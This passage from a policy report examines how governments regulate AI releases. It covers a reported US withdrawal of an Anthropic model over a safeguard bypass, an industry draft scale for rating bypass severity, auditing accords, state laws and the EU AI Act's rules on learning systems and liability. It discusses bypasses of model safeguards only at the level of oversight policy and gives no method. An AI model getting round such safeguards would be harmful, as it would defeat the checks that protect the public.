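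The complaint about the missing standard is hard to answer. The benchmark is classified, and it measures danger rather than safety. More than a month after the voluntary framework was due, advocates were still asking the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A developer can't tell from what the government published about Fable 5 whether its own model would pass, whereas a drug company that fails a trial at least knows which threshold it missed.

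Less evidence supports Cato's prediction of retaliation. Anthropic had reportedly given the government access before the launch, so its case doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Cato says OpenAI delayed a model for the same reason. OpenAI may have feared being treated as Anthropic was, or it may have shared the government's concern about hacking.

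Anthropic agrees with much of this criticism. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent and based on technical facts.

### A severity scale for bypasses

Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

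1. **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many tries it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily somebody else could find or obtain the technique.

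On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low for capability gain and breadth, while the officials' account implies high scores for both. Using the scale would have focused the disagreement on whether weaker models do the same things when given the same tasks. Testers can check this in a few days, though the scale alone would not have settled the disagreement.

The proposal doesn't yet include a method for combining the four scores or a threshold at which a model should be withdrawn from the market. Anthropic commits to an immediate response only for the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The scores can also change quickly. For example, a technique known to only three researchers scores low for discoverability, but its score rises if one of them posts it online.

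A subtler weakness of capability gain is that it depends on what else is available. As ordinary models improve, the same bypass will score lower, even if an attacker could do just as much damage with it. Each developer could then truthfully say that its model adds little to the danger, while the danger from all the models together grows. A regulator would also need an absolute measure of harm.

### Outside auditors by the end of the year

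On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it too, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

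The accord provides for audits but not government approval, and no authority can stop a release because an auditor is dissatisfied. It creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on December 3. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

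The auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor may therefore find that a company's controls work as designed even though the design is weak.

A competent outside auditor with access to the model and the Amazon report could still have helped in June by checking facts that officials and Anthropic disagreed about. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also cautions that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is notoriously difficult. Some conflict of interest remains when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

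### State disclosure laws and bills in Congress

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 itself doesn't require outside evaluators, and no state official has to accept the results before release. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state could sue a developer that misled the public as Cruise misled its regulators. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

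*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and it gives public bodies some power to check their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to assess models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

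The Fable 5 case supports that last concern. SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. A bypass that researchers discover before any attacker uses it would probably not count, so the event that led the federal government to pull Fable 5 worldwide might never have entered California's records.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring some outside test, since a law can let an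 agency choose the test and update it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing them. Developers who didn't would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would produce evidence on every such system, including those whose makers would rather not share it. But as introduced, it set no score that a system had to reach, so a system could still go on sale after a bad result.

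The Remote Access Security Act takes almost the opposite approach. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access to technology that already falls under export rules. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power in June. The bill would give an order like the one against Anthropic a firmer legal basis. But it concerns who may use a technology, so a developer subject to such an order could be as unsure as Anthropic was about what would make its model acceptable.

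## The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists what the maker of a "high-risk" AI system must do before selling it. It also has an explicit rule for systems that keep learning after they are sold.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts. The second is AI for uses the Act lists, including biometric identification, exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Cars remain mostly under vehicle-approval law.

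The duties for makers of high-risk systems don't apply yet. Most were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products.

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The company can keep selling new copies of the old design. The exemption gives companies a reason to release systems early and then avoid improving them.

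### The path to the CE mark

The Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". The provider's path to market has five steps:

1. **Risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them until it judges what remains acceptable.
2. **Testing.** It tests the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has fixed beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.
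3. **Documentation.** It compiles a technical file on the design, data and test results, and writes instructions for deployers.
4. **Conformity assessment.** The provider or a notified body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.
5. **Declaration and CE mark.** The provider declares in writing that the system complies, adds the mark, and keeps the file for ten years.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does the fourth step alone for nearly all the listed uses. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications. AI in products follows the procedure for the product, so a sepsis alarm sold in Europe would normally go to a notified body under medical-device law. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament.

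A provider assessing itself checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows the AI system does too, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. This is mostly a review of procedures and documents. The evidence of how the AI system behaves comes from the test results in the file, and the provider chose the tests and the pass marks.

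A notified body can examine the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for products. The body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, whereas a self-assessed system has no certificate to expire or renew.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Article 15 does require the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. This is an advantage over most approvals, because a hospital or researcher can later check the declared figure. But that figure is only as useful as the metric, as the results for Epic's sepsis model showed.

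Compliance can easily become mere paperwork. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates and whether it has completed robustness test reports. A provider with poor results could truthfully answer yes to both, though it would still have to argue that those results were appropriate.

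### Late standards and a Swiss certification scheme

Harmonised standards are supposed to make words like "appropriate" testable. If a provider follows them, the law presumes that its system complies. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The first one covers quality management, so it standardises the provider's procedures and not the system's behaviour.

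Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX have tried to fill the gap. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes their scheme, which draws on 38 laws, standards and guidelines. The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them, including procedures, documents and technical tests. It also uses 95 technical methods for examining a model.

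One objective is to define metrics for the system's performance. To meet it, the applicant chooses metrics for each task, justifies the choice, and states the performance it expects on its training and test data. The certifier can reject a weak justification, but the objective does not set a minimum score.

Other parts of the scheme measure behaviour directly. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes tests that add simulated noise to the inputs across the operating domain and record how performance changes. Another test checks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 diagnoses and gets 80 right, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

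The researchers tried the methods on real AI applications from industrial partners. The partners asked to remain anonymous, so the published worked example is an unrelated program that classifies images of skin lesions. Outsiders therefore can't compare the industrial systems' test results with how they later performed. The methods also did not yet cover data governance, fairness or privacy, all of which a hiring model would need.

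### When a change makes a new system

The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

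Schnurr (2026) wrote *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper works through several changes to a hiring tool. The table shows how the rules apply to changes in a similar model that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that the first assessment covered | No, as long as results stay within the planned limits |
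| Monthly retraining that it did not cover | Only if compliance is affected, for instance because the model becomes less accurate for women |
| Recordings of video interviews as a new data source | Almost certainly, unless the first assessment covered them |
| Ranking applicants for management jobs | Yes, on the better reading, if the first assessment covered only entry-level jobs |
| Ranking current staff for promotion | Yes, if the first assessment covered only recruitment |

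A model that starts analysing video could respond to accents or lighting, which the original tests could not have covered. Schnurr considers video analysis, new company data and use for promotions together likely to be a substantial modification, but is less definite about any one of these changes alone.

The new kind of job is a harder case. Promotion is a separate use on the Act's list, and Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. Using the system to hire managers is still recruitment, and Schnurr finds the law ambiguous about whether that change is substantial. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to the purpose the provider assessed. If the file covers only shop assistants, it contains no evidence about managers, so a new assessment should be necessary.

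A vendor could avoid the question by writing "all jobs" into its first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope. A broader scope should require broader evidence, but in recruitment the vendor judges that evidence itself. The FDA, by contrast, has to authorise a predetermined change plan before the maker can use it.

The vendor would also carry out any new assessment itself. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, it need not repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect. If the retailer makes the substantial modification, the retailer legally becomes the provider and must do the assessment. The original vendor must then supply documents, information about known failure modes, and technical access. A personnel department that uses the model for a new kind of job could take on the provider's duties without realising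 it.

The exception for learning systems is limited because a provider can fix in advance how a system will learn and how far its performance may move, but can't know what it will learn. A provider that retrains a system monthly can test each new version before release and keep the old one if the new one fails. If a system updates itself after every case, nobody can test each version before it is used unless the provider builds in a pause.

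### Feedback loops and connected systems

Systems that keep learning can also train on the results of their own mistakes. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's guide to the article, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, also uses a hiring assistant as its example.

Suppose that half the applicants for a job are women and that they are as good as the men. Each month, the model trains on the previous month's shortlist, and women's share of its new shortlist is 90% of their share in the training data. After n months, that share is

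50% × 0.9^n

which is 45% after one month, 27% after six and 14% after twelve. Each version would be within five percentage points of the data it had just learned from, so the vendor would have to compare it with the original applicants, much as the FDA wants updates compared with the original device. The vendor could also have recruiters choose some candidates without seeing the scores, which would give the model training data that it had not influenced.

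*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules. In practice, "as far as possible" gives a provider no measurable target. The duty on feedback loops also applies only to systems that continue to learn. A hiring model that no longer learns can still change the applicant pool if people find out which words raise their scores, and the provider would have to address that through its general risk management.

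A planned update to one system can also disrupt another. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The update was in the plan, so it needs no new assessment. But the second program, though unchanged, now receives estimates unlike those in its own tests and may miss deteriorating patients.

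### Duties after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after sale, under a plan included in the technical file. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and use it to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal the problem with the two hospital programs.

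The Commission was going to set a compulsory template for these monitoring plans. The Omnibus removed its power to do so and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin for the listed uses. A voluntary template lets companies fit the plan to their product but may make results harder to compare.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they suspect a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

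Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI to score credit, must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. An ordinary retailer that uses a hiring model generally doesn't have to. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

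Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or reasonably likely did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring model could count.

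Someone has to notice a bias before it can be reported. If the model shortlists 20% of male applicants and 18% of equally good female ones, a rejected woman can't tell that anything is wrong. An analyst would need records on about 6,000 men and 6,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers have that many applicants, but a vendor that pooled its customers' data might. Incident reports alone would probably miss the problem, so a good monitoring plan matters more here than a short reporting deadline.

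### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

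A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. A company that signs the code writes a framework stating which risks it will accept, evaluates each model against that framework, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report when it releases the model. It must update the report if, for example, further training or new tools materially change the model's abilities. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

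Much of the code concerns how the company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to divide four responsibilities among named parts of the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This could help when somebody finds a bypass, because it would be clear who has to act, but it is not evidence of how often the model fails.

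Only harmonised standards can create a presumption of compliance, so following the code doesn't create one. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

Nobody has to approve the model before release, but the AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU could therefore have acted against Claude Fable 5 without export controls. A developer could still disagree with the AI Office about which risks are acceptable.

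Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. That month, three advocacy groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That request seems reasonable, given that Cruise's crash reports were incomplete.

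It is also unclear when some of these duties begin. Developers often try out new models on public comparison websites or send some users' questions to an unreleased version. Schnurr notes that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models apparently don't.

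### Liability for products that learn

The EU's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The directive's explanatory notes add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so arguing that the system learned the behaviour by itself is a poor defence.

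Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from a software update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider may therefore be liable for harm caused by a planned update even if the AI Act did not require a new conformity assessment for it.

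A substantial modification also affects liability. Anyone who makes one outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer for the modified product. The modification also restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims. Where the AI Act defines the threshold for a substantial modification, the product liability directive uses the same one, so the unsettled cases in the hiring example could matter in lawsuits over other kinds of system.

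If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. A court also takes compliance into account, but complying frees the manufacturer from liability only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. A CE mark therefore gives a manufacturer far less protection than American premarket approval gave the maker of Charles Riegel's catheter.

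Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. This could help a patient whose sepsis an alarm failed to detect.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or lost earnings from a job that someone never got. An applicant whom the hiring model wrongly rejected would have to rely on employment, equality or data-protection law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.
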